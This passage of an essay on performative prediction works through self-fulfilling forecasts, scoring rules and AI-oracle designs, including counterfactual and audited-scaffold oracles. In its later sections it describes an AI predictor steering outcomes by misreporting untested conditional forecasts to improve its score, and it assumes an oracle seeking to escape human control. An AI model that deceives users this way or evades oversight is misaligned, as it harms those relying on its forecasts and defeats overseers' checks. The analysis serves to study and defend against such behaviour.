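Grading by squared error leads to the same choice. The expected squared error is 0.250 for an announcement of 50 percent and 0.256 for 49 percent, and that difference of 0.006 decides whether the student will probably pass or probably fail. If the event had been a bad one, such as a flood that people prevent when they hear a high enough forecast, the smallest-gap rule would have led to the better outcome, but only by luck.

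The teacher also has to allow for errors in the map. If the student really starts to relax at 45 percent, a forecast of 49 percent leaves her with a 30 percent chance. A forecast of 20 percent would be safer but less accurate, because it would be 60 points away from her actual chance.

An honest alternative, similar to the conditional forecasts of Boeken and colleagues, is for the teacher to say that the student's chance is 80 percent if she studies hard and 30 percent if she doesn't. This is true whatever the student does, but she might still relax after hearing it. The map doesn't show the effect of this statement, because the teacher asked only about single numbers. The teacher should ask the oracle what would follow from announcing it, and add the answer to the map.

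### Forecasting and steering

In Kim and Perdomo's terms, choosing between 49 and 50 percent means choosing between two losses. Someone who wants accurate forecasts uses the squared error, (ŷ − y)², and someone who wants the event to happen uses 1 − y. The forecast ŷ doesn't appear in 1 − y, so a person with this loss judges an announcement only by its effect on the outcome.

The table below gives the two losses for the founder's map. The last column is for a founder who wants to succeed but also minds being wrong, so her loss is the chance of failure plus the gap between the forecast and the real chance.

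| Announcement | Chance of success | Expected squared error | Chance of failure | Chance of failure plus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.050 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 95% | 93.3% | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

Squared error is lowest for announcements of 0 and 100 percent, which tie at 0.050. Announcing 0 percent nearly guarantees that the company fails and announcing 100 percent nearly guarantees that it succeeds, so the result is easy to forecast in both cases. A user who only wants to minimize squared error has no reason to prefer 100 percent, while a user who only wants success announces it. The founder who counts a point of error as heavily as a point of lost success announces about 95 percent.

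Near 90 percent, raising the announced forecast by one point adds about 0.8 points to her chance of success and 0.2 to the gap, so each point of error brings almost four points of success. For exactly 90 percent to be her best choice, she would have to count a point of error as at least four times as bad as a point of lost success. If she penalised the square of the gap instead, no penalty would be heavy enough, because the square of a tiny exaggeration is almost nothing. A person can therefore care quite a lot about honesty and still publish a forecast that is a little too high.

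A survey of the field, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), describes this conflict between predictive accuracy and steering as a recurring theme. It divides most of the proposed algorithms into those that look for a stable point and those that minimise a loss measured after the world has reacted to the forecast. On the founder's map, an algorithm of the first type could meet its objective by ending at 10 percent, and one of the second type, given squared error, could meet its objective by announcing 0 or 100 percent.

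### Whether to publish only true forecasts

The founder can compare her candidate forecasts on five grounds: the value of the outcome, the truth of the forecast, its stability, how badly an error in the map would hurt her, and the interests of the people who react. A forecast of 10 percent is true and stable, and an error of half a point in the map moves it by only one point. But publishing it leaves her company with a 10 percent chance of success, compared with 40 percent if she publishes nothing, so she can't choose on truth and stability alone.

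Forecasts of 80 percent and 90 percent are both true, but 90 percent leads to a better outcome. Her choice is therefore between 90 percent and something higher, and it depends on how much weight truth deserves.

A strong reason to insist on a true forecast is that other people rely on it. Suppose a bank offers the company $100,000 and will get back $104,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The bank breaks even when the chance of success is about 96 percent. If the founder announces 100 percent, the bank expects to gain $4,000, but the real chance is 95 percent, so it loses $1,200 on average. If she had announced 90 percent, the bank would rightly have refused the loan. The false forecast works partly by getting people to accept bets they would turn down if they knew the odds.

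*Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) groups philosophers' objections to choosing forecasts for their effects under four wrongs. The forecaster hides what she is doing, since she seems to be informing people but is trying to influence them. She may take on a role that nobody gave her; for example, people expect politicians, but not scientists, to promise victory in a war. She misdescribes what she is forecasting. And she may bring about an outcome that some of the people affected don't want. Winsberg and Harvard, whose criticism of epidemic models Ortmann discusses, conclude that influencing people in this way "is never a legitimate purpose for a model".

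Most of these objections apply to the founder's 100 percent forecast. The second objection is weaker, since investors know that founders promote their companies. But they believe this forecast because it is supposed to come from the oracle.

False forecasts also make later forecasts less effective. A single failure refutes a forecast of 100 percent. If twenty founders with similar maps each published that forecast, about one of their companies would fail, and investors would begin to discount forecasts attributed to the oracle. According to van Basshuysen's *Performative Power in Science*, a forecast's effect on its target depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it and how relevant it is to them. When fewer people accept the forecasts, the response map becomes flatter, and the next founder who truthfully announces 90 percent will benefit less.

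One argument against restricting the choice to true forecasts is that the restriction does little to limit steering. On this map, moving from a true forecast of 10 percent to a true forecast of 90 percent changes the company's chance by 80 points, while moving from 90 to a false 100 changes it by only five points. A founder who promises never to publish a false forecast therefore keeps nearly all of the ability to steer the outcome. The restriction can also leave three of Ortmann's four wrongs in place. A true forecast of 90 percent can still hide the fact that somebody chose it, that person may have had no authority to choose, and the money it attracts may come out of another company's funding.

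A bad choice of forecast is also hard to notice when the forecast comes true. If the founder announces 10 percent and the company fails, the forecast looks good, and comparing it with the result won't reveal that 90 percent would have been equally correct. King and Mertens argue that people and machines alike miss the mistakes behind self-fulfilling prophecies because these prophecies give no error signal.

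Sometimes the alternatives to a false or slanted forecast are bad enough to make the restriction look unreasonable. Ortmann's example is climate policy. Researchers often model climate negotiations as a tragedy of the commons, in which each country gains by continuing to emit, whatever the others do. The philosopher Matthew Kopec worries that governments that accept this model will conclude that cooperation is hopeless, and so make the model true. If he is right, a scientist who knows about the effect can't avoid influencing the outcome, because repeating the model discourages cooperation and replacing it with a more hopeful one encourages it. Ortmann concludes that when every option influences the outcome, it must be possible to justify one of them.

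In 2021 van Basshuysen, Khosrowi and two colleagues proposed a middle position on Covid-19 models that had overestimated infections, partly because people heard the forecasts and stayed at home. They argued that we may count such an effect in a model's favour afterwards, but that scientists shouldn't choose a model in order to produce it. Ortmann replies that a scientist who can foresee the effect would have to pretend not to. The founder is in that position once she has read the map, because she knows what each forecast would do and can't go back to choosing without that knowledge.

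A forecaster who accounts for people's reactions, so that the forecast comes out true, still has to choose which forecast to publish. Ortmann, following Khosrowi, argues this about epidemic models. The founder has three forecasts to choose from, each of which would come true if published.

*Educational Falsehoods* (Lepoutre, 2025) is the most direct defence of useful falsehoods. Lepoutre rejects the common view that experts must never tell the public something they know to be false. He argues that some falsehoods leave people better informed than the truth would. For instance, members of a climate panel who disagree with the majority's estimate of sea-level rise sometimes keep quiet so that the panel can give a single figure. This exaggerates how far the panel agrees. But the public tends to greatly overestimate how much climate scientists disagree, so the exaggeration brings people closer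 to a true belief about the strength of the evidence.

This defence covers a founder who rounds 87.3 percent to 90 because her investors find round numbers easier to use. It doesn't cover the forecast of 100 percent, from which the investors learn nothing true and come to believe that they face no risk. It doesn't obviously cover the exam teacher who says 20 percent either, because the student would study harder but have a worse idea of her own chances. Lepoutre himself has qualms about a similar falsehood, which was also meant to change what people did. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the American health official Anthony Fauci played down how well masks worked, partly to save them for hospital staff.

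On the founder's map, I don't think the case for an exception is very strong. By publishing only true forecasts she gives up at most five points, and the bank and the next founder would bear much of the harm if she published a false one. She can reasonably rule out any forecast that differs by more than about a point from the outcome the map gives for it, since the map is no more precise than that, and then choose by outcome among the rest. That leaves forecasts from about 8 to 12 percent and from about 76 to 93 percent. She should probably stay at 90 or a little below, because she can't tell a one-point exaggeration from an error in the map, and the investors would bear the loss if she guessed wrong.

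The exam case is harder because no single number passes any sensible filter. Telling the student the truth in two parts is better than telling her either 20 or 50 percent, if it works, and the teacher can ask the oracle whether it would. If the oracle predicts that she would relax anyway, the teacher has to choose between a false forecast that helps her and publishing no forecast, which also has an entry in the map.

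Openness affects all of these judgements. Ortmann points out that economists who design auctions use their models to bring about a particular kind of bidding, and nobody accuses them of deceit, because a government asked them to do it and the bidders know that somebody designed the rules. Central banks publish inflation forecasts partly to keep people's expectations steady. If the founder said, "I'm publishing this forecast because I think it will come true if you believe it," she would no longer be hiding what she was doing, but she would also be making a different announcement.

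### What the investors know

Every entry in the map assumes that the investors hear only one number, so the entry for 90 percent may be wrong if they find out that the founder chose it from several forecasts. Some will reason that 90 percent was the most flattering true forecast available and hold back. Others may reason that the forecast comes true as long as everybody acts on it, and invest because they expect the rest to do so. The map doesn't show which reaction would have more effect.

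The same difficulty kept her from publishing the whole map, and it can affect even a conditional forecast. Ortmann gives the example of an economist who announces that a bank will suffer a run if 10 percent of its customers withdraw their money. The statement may be correct at the time, but it makes customers who hear it nervous, and afterwards 5 percent may be enough to start the run.

If the founder expects the investors to learn that she chose the forecast, she can ask for a second map for the case where they know this and know which forecasts she chose from. The self-consistent forecasts on that map may not be 10, 80 and 90 percent. The map she uses has to match what the investors will know when they decide, including anything a colleague might tell them.

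## Who else could pick among the self-consistent forecasts

Once the founder knows how the outcome depends on the forecast, she can choose among 10, 80 and 90 percent herself. She may not want to make that choice, and her investors may not want her to, since she gains from a flattering forecast. Researchers have studied several ways to choose without her. The predictor could give whichever forecast earns it the best score. She could ask only about a world in which nobody reads the answer. The predictor could report a set of probabilities that follows from a fixed rule, or a separate program could choose by written criteria.

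### Letting the score decide

The simplest arrangement is to train the oracle to get the best possible Brier score and to publish whatever it announces. The expected score of an announcement p is the sum of two parts:

(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)).

The first part is the squared error of the forecast. The second measures how uncertain the event remains, and is largest when the chance is 50 percent and zero when the outcome is certain. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first part, because her forecast doesn't change the chance of rain. The founder's oracle can also reduce the second, by making the startup's future easier to predict.

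For a true forecast the first part is zero, so the score is p(1 − p). Forecasts of 10 and 90 percent tie at 0.09 only because Heitzig put those two crossings equally far from 50 percent. If the upper crossing were at 85 percent, its score would be 0.128, and the oracle would score best among the true forecasts by announcing 10 percent. The company would then probably fail, because the oracle would have picked the forecast whose outcome was easier to predict.

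The oracle can do better still with a false forecast. Moving slightly away from a true forecast adds almost nothing to the first part, since the square of a tiny error is minute, but it changes the second part in proportion to the move. On a rising map, the oracle therefore gains by shading its forecast towards 0 or 100 percent. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero shows where the gain stops:

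p − R(p) = R′(p)(p − ½),

where R′(p) is the slope of the map. The error in the best-scoring forecast equals the slope times the forecast's distance from one half.

A second startup has investors who react only mildly, with R(p) = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7). Its only true forecast is 70 percent, but the best-scoring forecast is 80 percent, which leads to a real chance of 72.5 percent. The oracle overstates the chance by 7.5 points to improve its expected score from 0.210 to 0.205. On the founder's steeper map, the score keeps improving toward the ends of the scale, where the false forecasts of 0 and 100 percent tie for the best score at 0.05.

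Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this extends beyond the Brier score. For every scoring rule that would make honesty the single best policy if forecasts had no effects, some response map has exactly one true forecast and a false forecast that scores better. If smooth response maps are drawn at random from a sufficiently varied distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never true, except possibly at the ends of the scale.

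They also show that, with the Brier score, the forecast's error can't exceed the steepest slope of the map times the forecast's distance from one half. If the steepest slope is 0.2, the error is at most 10 percentage points. When they simulated straight-line maps, the worst errors reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5, where the worst error was 25 percentage points. On steeper lines the worst errors shrank, because the outcome follows the announcement so closely that nearly any forecast comes true.

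For events with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random response maps. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the average distance between the announced and actual probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. These are toy maps, and real audiences may react more or less strongly.

A different scoring rule can fix some of this. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules whose best-scoring forecast is as close to the truth as the designer likes, provided the designer knows a limit on the slope of the map. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more important in some parts of the probability scale than in others, so an AI trained with one might forecast well near 67 percent and badly near 50. Every rule with this guarantee has the same defect, and no rule can give the guarantee when there are three or more possible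 outcomes.

A repaired rule still picks among true forecasts, favouring either the highest or the lowest depending on how its designer set it up. Suppose the designer changes the Brier score, where lower is better, by subtracting one point whenever the company succeeds. If forecasts had no effect on the outcome, the oracle couldn't influence this bonus, so the rule would still reward honesty. On the founder's map, though, a forecast of 90 percent now has an expected score of 0.09 − 0.9 = −0.81 and a forecast of 10 percent has 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, so the oracle scores better by forecasting 90 percent. The designer has decided that the company should succeed and has given the oracle a stake in its success, which people build oracles partly to avoid.

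Grading the oracle only on whether its forecasts match outcomes on average removes the reward for extreme forecasts, but doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast it gives. Perdomo shows how poor the result can be, using a map where the event's chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50 percent and one point below any higher forecast. No single forecast matches the event's chance, but a forecaster can still match outcomes on average by randomising around 50 percent. The expected squared error is then about 0.25, the highest possible on this map, while always forecasting 0 or 100 percent would give an error of 0.01.

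Kehrenberg and colleagues note that Perdomo's result is close to that of Oesterheld and colleagues. Oesterheld and colleagues worry about an oracle that makes the world more predictable to improve its score, whereas Perdomo argues that a good predictor should steer, because predicting well in social settings includes shaping what happens. On his map every forecast is within a percentage point of the truth, so whoever announces the forecast can give the event almost any probability. Squared error is then lowest when the event is almost certain or almost impossible, and it is the same in both cases. If the event is a disease, a patient would want the choice to depend on more than squared error.

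Oesterheld and colleagues also describe training methods that lead to true forecasts without any preference among them. For a single probability, the simplest method is the re-forecasting the founder did by hand. They think such an oracle could be safer, because its forecasts are honest and it doesn't choose among them to serve a goal. Which forecast it reaches then depends on the starting point. This protects the founder from an oracle with a goal, but it leaves her company's future to chance.

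### Asking about a world where nobody reads the answer

The founder could avoid the problem by asking a question with only one true answer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke designed what they call a counterfactual oracle for this purpose. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape human control, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it.

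The oracle first writes down its answer, o. Then, with a small probability, an "erasure" happens. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome F and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule S. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives nothing and its operators switch it off before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

I · S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that manipulates its readers earns the oracle nothing, since it earns rewards only when it has no readers. Its best policy is to report the expected value of F given an erasure. For the founder, that is the 40 percent chance her startup has without any forecast. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the design doesn't need a reward at all, because a simple sequence predictor can make the same kind of forecast.

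The design works as intended, but its answer may be of little use to the founder. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was erased, the company's profit was between 0 and 25. When people read the forecast, the profit was 70 percent of what it would have been without one, plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero when forecasts were erased, but not when people read them. For example, a company that would earn 6 without a forecast earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company.

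These numbers illustrate Heitzig's objection. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the oracle to be safe even if it is hostile, and they could fairly reply that a safe answer is better than a dangerous one, even if it answers a less useful question. The two questions have nearly the same answer when a forecast has little influence on the outcome, but the founder's forecast has a large influence.

The design also has practical drawbacks. Erasures have to happen sometimes, and somebody has to measure the outcome when they do. An answer about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. If her forecast were erased, the founder would have to approach her investors without one. She couldn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which she reads the second answer.

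Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read the answer but restricts it to a short list of answers its operators consider safe. This might stop an oracle from persuading people to release it. It wouldn't help the founder, because 10, 80 and 90 percent would all be on the list. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for this design are those where giving an answer can make that answer likely, and the founder's question is one of them.

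### Answering with a set

Heitzig wants the oracle to describe the world in which people do read its answer. People consult oracles to act on what they learn, so he accepts that the answer will influence them, but he tries to remove the oracle's freedom to choose the influence. His oracle reports a set C of probabilities, such as "10 or 90 percent", and a mathematical rule determines the set.

Let f(C) be the startup's chance after the oracle announces C. If C contains a single number, f(C) is the entry for that number in the response map. If C is empty, the oracle has declined to answer, and f(C) is 0.4.

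A natural first requirement, that f(C) lie in C, is too weak to determine which set the oracle should give. The set containing only 10 percent and the set containing only 90 percent both meet it, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0 to 100 percent also always meets it, but gives the founder no information. The requirement also ignores how readers use a set. Someone who hears "10 or 90 percent" may settle on 90 and act on that.

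Heitzig therefore requires C to contain exactly the outcomes that can follow when a reader settles on some part of C:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a part of C }.

The parts include all of C and the empty set. Whichever part the reader adopts, the resulting chance is in the answer, and every chance in the answer can result from adopting some part. Several sets may satisfy this equation, and the oracle must report the smallest, meaning the one that lies inside all the others. Such a set always exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, because enlarging C can only enlarge the collection on the right-hand side.

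To compute the smallest set, start with the empty set, collect the outcomes of all its parts, and repeat with the result. This requires knowing how people react to sets as well as to single numbers. Heitzig assumes that ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome towards the baseline of 0.4:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) · R(m) + 0.6w · 0.4,

where m is the midpoint of the range that C covers and w is its width. The first rounds are as follows.

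| Round | Set |
|---|---|
| 0 | Empty |
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.308, 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.227, 0.273, 0.308, 0.400 |

In round 2, the new value 0.308 is the chance after announcing 0.4. In round 3, 0.227 is the chance after announcing 0.308, and 0.273 is the chance after announcing "0.308 or 0.400".

Heitzig continues this on a fine grid. The smallest set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40. It includes the true forecast of 0.10 but not 0.80 or 0.90, because the process starts at the baseline of 0.40 and can't cross the watershed at 0.80. If the baseline had been 0.82, the whole set would have been between 0.82 and 0.90. The rule doesn't favor high or low probabilities, since it works the same way if "success" and "failure" swap places, but the answer still depends heavily on the startup's chance of success without a forecast.

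The scattered values would be awkward to publish, so Heitzig also considers oracles that may report only intervals. Suppose that announcing a spread of values never causes an outcome outside the range that the individual values would cause, and that the map rises without jumps. Then the interval runs from the baseline to the forecast where repeated correction ends. In the founder's case, the oracle would report "between 10 and 40 percent". For a question like tomorrow's weather, where the forecast has no influence, the smallest set is just the ordinary single forecast.

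The computation can treat all the true forecasts alike by starting from the baseline together with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, which gives every value from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig calls the choice between this even-handed set and the smallest one a "real modelling decision". Somebody has to make it before the oracle answers, and it matters here because the founder can learn that success is within reach only from the even-handed set.

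A rule that gives the oracle no choice can still harm the person who asks. Under Heitzig's own formula, announcing the smallest set leaves the startup with a chance of about 22 percent, compared with 40 percent if the oracle declines to answer. Announcing the even-handed set gives about 41 percent, almost the same as declining. Heitzig's aim was to stop the oracle from pursuing its own goals, not to get the founder a good outcome, and the rule achieves that aim if the oracle predicts the reactions honestly.

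### Is the whole map just the uninformative set?

Heitzig considers an even simpler answer that involves no choice, which is to report every outcome that any announcement could cause. For the startup, that is everything from 5 to 95 percent. He rejects this answer because it contains every set that satisfies his equation, so it "tells us almost nothing", and because it stops being accurate once people read it. Readers who settle on some part of the 5-to-95 range can produce only chances between about 7.5 and 93 percent, so the ends of the range never occur.

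The same criticism doesn't apply to the response map. It also covers every outcome that a listed announcement could cause, but it records which announcement leads to which outcome. A second startup could have the founder's map reversed, so that announcing 0 percent gives a 95 percent chance and announcing 100 percent gives a 5 percent chance. Both startups have the same set of possible outcomes. A founder who had only that set, and not the map, couldn't tell which startup was hers and might announce 100 percent when she should announce 0.

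Heitzig's second reason counts somewhat against the map, because the map may also stop being accurate once investors see it. But the founder can use the map without publishing it.

Heitzig's work does suggest an improvement to the founder's request. The founder's map has rows only for single numbers and for silence. She could add rows for ranges, such as "between 10 and 40 percent" and "between 10 and 90 percent", and see what announcing each would do.

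### Leaving the choice to an audited program

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the scaffold, the program around the predictor, chooses among true forecasts. Under their Requirement 5.19, every such choice must follow explicit, audited criteria, and the requirement specifically covers breaking ties among several self-consistent forecasts.

They say the scaffold may compare how well candidates agree with fixed data, use a fixed set of tests, or prefer the forecast with the smallest gap between the announcement and its predicted outcome. It may also use the predictor's own estimates of harm, for example by preferring the candidate with the lower predicted chance of a harmful event that the designers specified in advance.

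Most of these criteria don't help the founder. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent all have a gap of zero, and the data available before the announcement fit them equally well. In a real map, small errors would break the tie. If every entry were half a point too low, a scaffold that released the forecast with the smallest gap would choose about 9 percent. An auditor who checked the code section by section would find nothing wrong.

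The preference for less harm separates the candidates, but the result depends on how harm is defined. Suppose the designers define harm as the company's failure. The scaffold compares the log-odds of harm, ln(h / (1 − h)) for a chance of harm h, with and without the release. Silence leaves a 60 percent chance of failure, with log-odds of 0.41. Announcing the 10 percent forecast raises the chance of failure to 90 percent, with log-odds of 2.20. The guardrail blocks any release that raises the log-odds by more than a set threshold, so it blocks this one if the threshold is below 1.79. Between the remaining candidates, the scaffold prefers the 90 percent forecast, which has the lower chance of failure.

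Now suppose the harmful event is that investors lose their money. If a forecast of 10 percent scares every investor away, nobody can lose money, and the scaffold selects the forecast that ruins the company. Both definitions of the harmful event are reasonable, and an auditor could approve either.

Bengio and colleagues mostly have much larger harms in mind, such as an AI system that escapes human oversight or helps one actor seize a dangerous amount of power. Whether a startup succeeds will hardly affect those, so the three forecasts would have nearly equal predicted harms, and the scaffold would need another criterion. They also acknowledge that they don't resolve the very difficult question of how to choose the right harmful event. Their comparison with silence assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and they say cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

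Written criteria have an advantage over a score or a starting point because people can read them, object to them and change them before the oracle answers. Heitzig offers his smallest-set rule as a candidate for this step, since it leaves the scaffold nothing to decide. He notes that his rule produces a set, but the scaffold releases a single answer.

### What the founder doesn't learn

Under each arrangement, the founder receives an answer but misses something that would matter to her decision.

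| What settles the answer | What the founder receives | What she doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| The best Brier score | 0 or 100 percent | That the forecast is false, and that the opposite one scores equally well |
| A question about an unread answer | 40 percent | What happens if she publishes any forecast |
| The smallest set | 10 to 26 percent, and some values up to 40 | That 80 and 90 percent would also come true |
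| The even-handed set | 10 to 90 percent | Which forecasts in the range are true, and what each would do |
| An audited program | One of 10, 80 and 90 percent | What the rejected forecasts would have led to |

A sufficiently detailed map contains all of this. The founder can use it to calculate the Brier score of every row and look up the entry for silence. If she also asked about ranges, she can work out Heitzig's sets, and if she also asked about harms, she can apply the audited program's criteria. But she couldn't reconstruct the map from these results. For example, someone who hears only "10 to 90 percent" can't work out that announcing 85 percent gives a chance of 85.5 percent.

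The map is less useful to the investors, because it lets the founder pick the forecast that suits her, which a fixed rule would prevent. She can reduce this risk by writing down her criterion before she asks for the map. For example, she could commit to publishing the true forecast with the highest chance of success, which on this map is 90 percent. An auditor with access to the map could then check that she kept to it. This would meet much of what Bengio and colleagues ask of a scaffold, and the founder would still set the goal.

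## How a predictor can steer by misreporting outcomes that are never tested

An auditor can check the founder's choice against the map, but there is almost no way to check the map itself. If she publishes 90 percent, her company's success or failure is evidence about only the entry for 90 percent. The entries for the other hundred announcements, and for silence, are *untested entries*. An oracle can misreport them without damaging its record, even though the founder relies on them when she decides which forecasts to reject.

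### What one false entry can gain

Suppose a charity asks an oracle how likely it is to reach its fundraising target, and its director is choosing between two forecasts to announce. If she announces 50 percent, donors think their gifts could make the difference, and the chance is 50 percent. If she announces 5 percent, most donors don't give, and the chance is 5 percent. Either forecast would be accurate if announced. The director wants to reach the target, so she announces 50 percent if the oracle correctly tells her how the chance depends on the announcement.

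Suppose also that the oracle aims for the best Brier score on whichever entry the outcome tests. With an honest map, that entry is 50 percent, and its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The oracle can do better by falsely reporting that announcing 50 percent would lead to a chance of only 2 percent. The director then announces 5 percent, and the accurate entry for that announcement has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The charity's chance has dropped from 50 percent to 5, but the oracle's record looks excellent because the outcome doesn't test the false entry, which is for an announcement the director didn't make.

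Exaggerating the other entry wouldn't help the oracle. It would have to report that announcing 5 percent leads to a chance above 50 percent, and the director would then test that entry. If the oracle reported 51 percent, its expected loss would be 0.46² + 0.0475, or about 0.26, slightly worse than honesty. In this example, then, the lie that helps the oracle is one that leads the director to reject an option. The lie can be small, because if she publishes only forecasts that the map shows to be accurate to within one percentage point, an entry of 48 percent for the announcement of 50 is enough to rule it out.

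*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example with higher stakes. Extra care would cut the death rate for a certain type of intensive-care patient from 90 percent to 20 percent. If the predictor reports both rates honestly, the hospital gives the extra care, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.16. If it instead reports that more than 90 percent will die even with extra care, the hospital withholds that care, and the expected loss falls to 0.09.

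Other scoring rules have the same problem. In 2010 the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved that if a user always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule makes a lone predictor honest about which option is best. (A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to build in the user's preferences.) In their example, which Hudson retells, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, and a higher score is better. One option succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. The predictor expects to score −0.69 if it is honest and −0.56 if it misleads the user into choosing the worse option. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) attributes this to the user making only one decision, which means that only one of the conditional forecasts is ever tested.

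Consulting several experts doesn't automatically help. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts bet on the result of each option and the organiser cancels the bets on options that aren't chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an expert gains by lying. A company will build whichever of solar and wind power looks more likely to make a profit. The market's current forecast is a two-thirds chance of a profit for solar and two fifths for wind. The last expert to bet knows that solar's true chance is one third, and agrees with the market about wind. If she says so, the company builds wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she reports solar truthfully but claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company builds solar, and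 she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. Her lie gives the company a one-third chance of a profit instead of two fifths.

A fixed rule for choosing the forecast doesn't remove the problem, because the rule uses the untested entries as inputs. Heitzig takes the oracle's estimate for every hypothetical answer as given. His smallest set starts from the estimate for declining to answer, which can't be checked against an outcome once the oracle has answered. The oracle could overstate that estimate enough to move its whole answer from the lower end of the founder's map to the upper end.

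Ordinary training on past records doesn't reward such lies, since nobody acted on the answers the model gave during training. Hudson lists four ways they could still arise. A model might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Competition between developers might select for models that steer. A model trained only on past records might behave in an unforeseen way once its answers have effects. Or developers might build powerful models by some method other than the usual gradient updates. On the third possibility, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out in an earlier post that the training data contain no cases in which the prediction affects the outcome, so the data don't determine how the model will behave in such cases.

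Competition can produce this steering even if no oracle plans anything. Suppose some oracles happen to understate the chances of uncertain options, and charities buy whichever oracle has the best record. The record includes only forecasts that were tested, so those oracles will look more accurate than honest ones and sell better.

### Making every announcement some of the time

Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring method can reward honesty about every entry only if the user gives every option some chance of being taken. If two experts disagree only about an option that the user never takes, they expect the same score from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, even though their honest reports would differ.

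Taking each option occasionally is not enough to prevent misreporting. Suppose the director makes the announcement that looks better on the map 95 percent of the time and the other one 5 percent of the time. If the oracle misreports the outcome of announcing 50 percent so that it looks worse, she will still make that announcement one time in twenty, and the false entry will then have an expected loss of 0.48² + 0.25 = 0.48. This happens so rarely that the oracle still does better by misreporting. Chen and colleagues therefore divide each score by the probability of the announcement that led to it. A loss after an announcement with a 5 percent chance counts 20 times, and a loss after one with a 95 percent chance counts about 1.05 times.

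| How the director announces and the developers score | Expected loss, honest map | Expected loss, false entry of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better-looking announcement | 0.250 | 0.048 |
| The other one 5% of the time, plain scores | 0.240 | 0.069 |
| The other one 5% of the time, weighted scores | 0.298 | 0.528 |

In the last row the probability and the weight cancel, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. The oracle's expected loss is the sum of the losses on both entries, whichever announcement the director favours. It can't lower that sum by changing her choice, so it does best by getting both entries right. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and the assistant scales up the marks for the less likely questions, students do best by preparing equally for all of them.

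The drawback is that the director sometimes has to make an announcement she believes is worse. One time in twenty she announces 5 percent, and the charity's chance falls from 50 percent to 5. This lowers the chance by 2.25 percentage points on average, far less than the 45-point drop the lie would cause. She could cut the average loss to about half a point by making the worse announcement only 1 percent of the time, but the weight would then be 100, and a single unlucky test would outweigh the rest of the oracle's record.

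A longer map makes this worse. If the founder spread a 5 percent chance evenly over the hundred announcements she likes less, each would have a chance of 0.05 percent and a weight of 2,000. She would also have to publish forecasts she knows to be false, such as 40 percent when that forecast leads to a chance of 31 percent. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to randomly taking an option that is bad enough, that they may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that tiny probabilities require huge amounts of training data. It helps that, as Chen and colleagues note, the founder can read the map first and then choose any probabilities, as long as none is zero and the oracle expects her to do this.

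### Paying for the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid random choices by asking the expert only which option is best and what to expect from it. The user then always takes the recommended option. They prove that this scheme can reward the expert for an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of the option's average value to the user, but not for any further detail about its possible results. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would lead the expert to recommend options that are easy to predict.

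In their scheme, the expert buys shares in the user's project. Suppose a full share in the charity's appeal pays 1 point if the charity reaches its target, and the price rises in step with the amount the oracle has already bought. If the oracle recommends announcing 50 percent, it buys until the price reaches 0.5. It then holds half a share, which cost 0.125 and is worth 0.25 on average, so its expected profit is 0.125. If it recommends announcing 5 percent, its expected profit is only about 0.001. So it recommends 50 percent, and the amount it buys reveals that it thinks the chance is 50 percent. The payment has the same effect as the Brier score with a bonus for success, which also gives the oracle a stake in the event.

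This protects the director from the lie, but she gets one row instead of a map, and she has to put a value on each possible result before she asks. That is easy for an appeal that either reaches its target or doesn't. Hudson objects that it is very hard for complicated outcomes, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the user values or her ability to report it.

All of these payments also assume that the predictor cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) drops that assumption and offers rules that compensate an expert for decisions the expert dislikes. To use these rules, the user has to know what the expert wants and how strongly. The paper also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event that the expert forecasts, so its model doesn't cover the charity, whose announcement changes its chance of success.

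### Two predictors in competition

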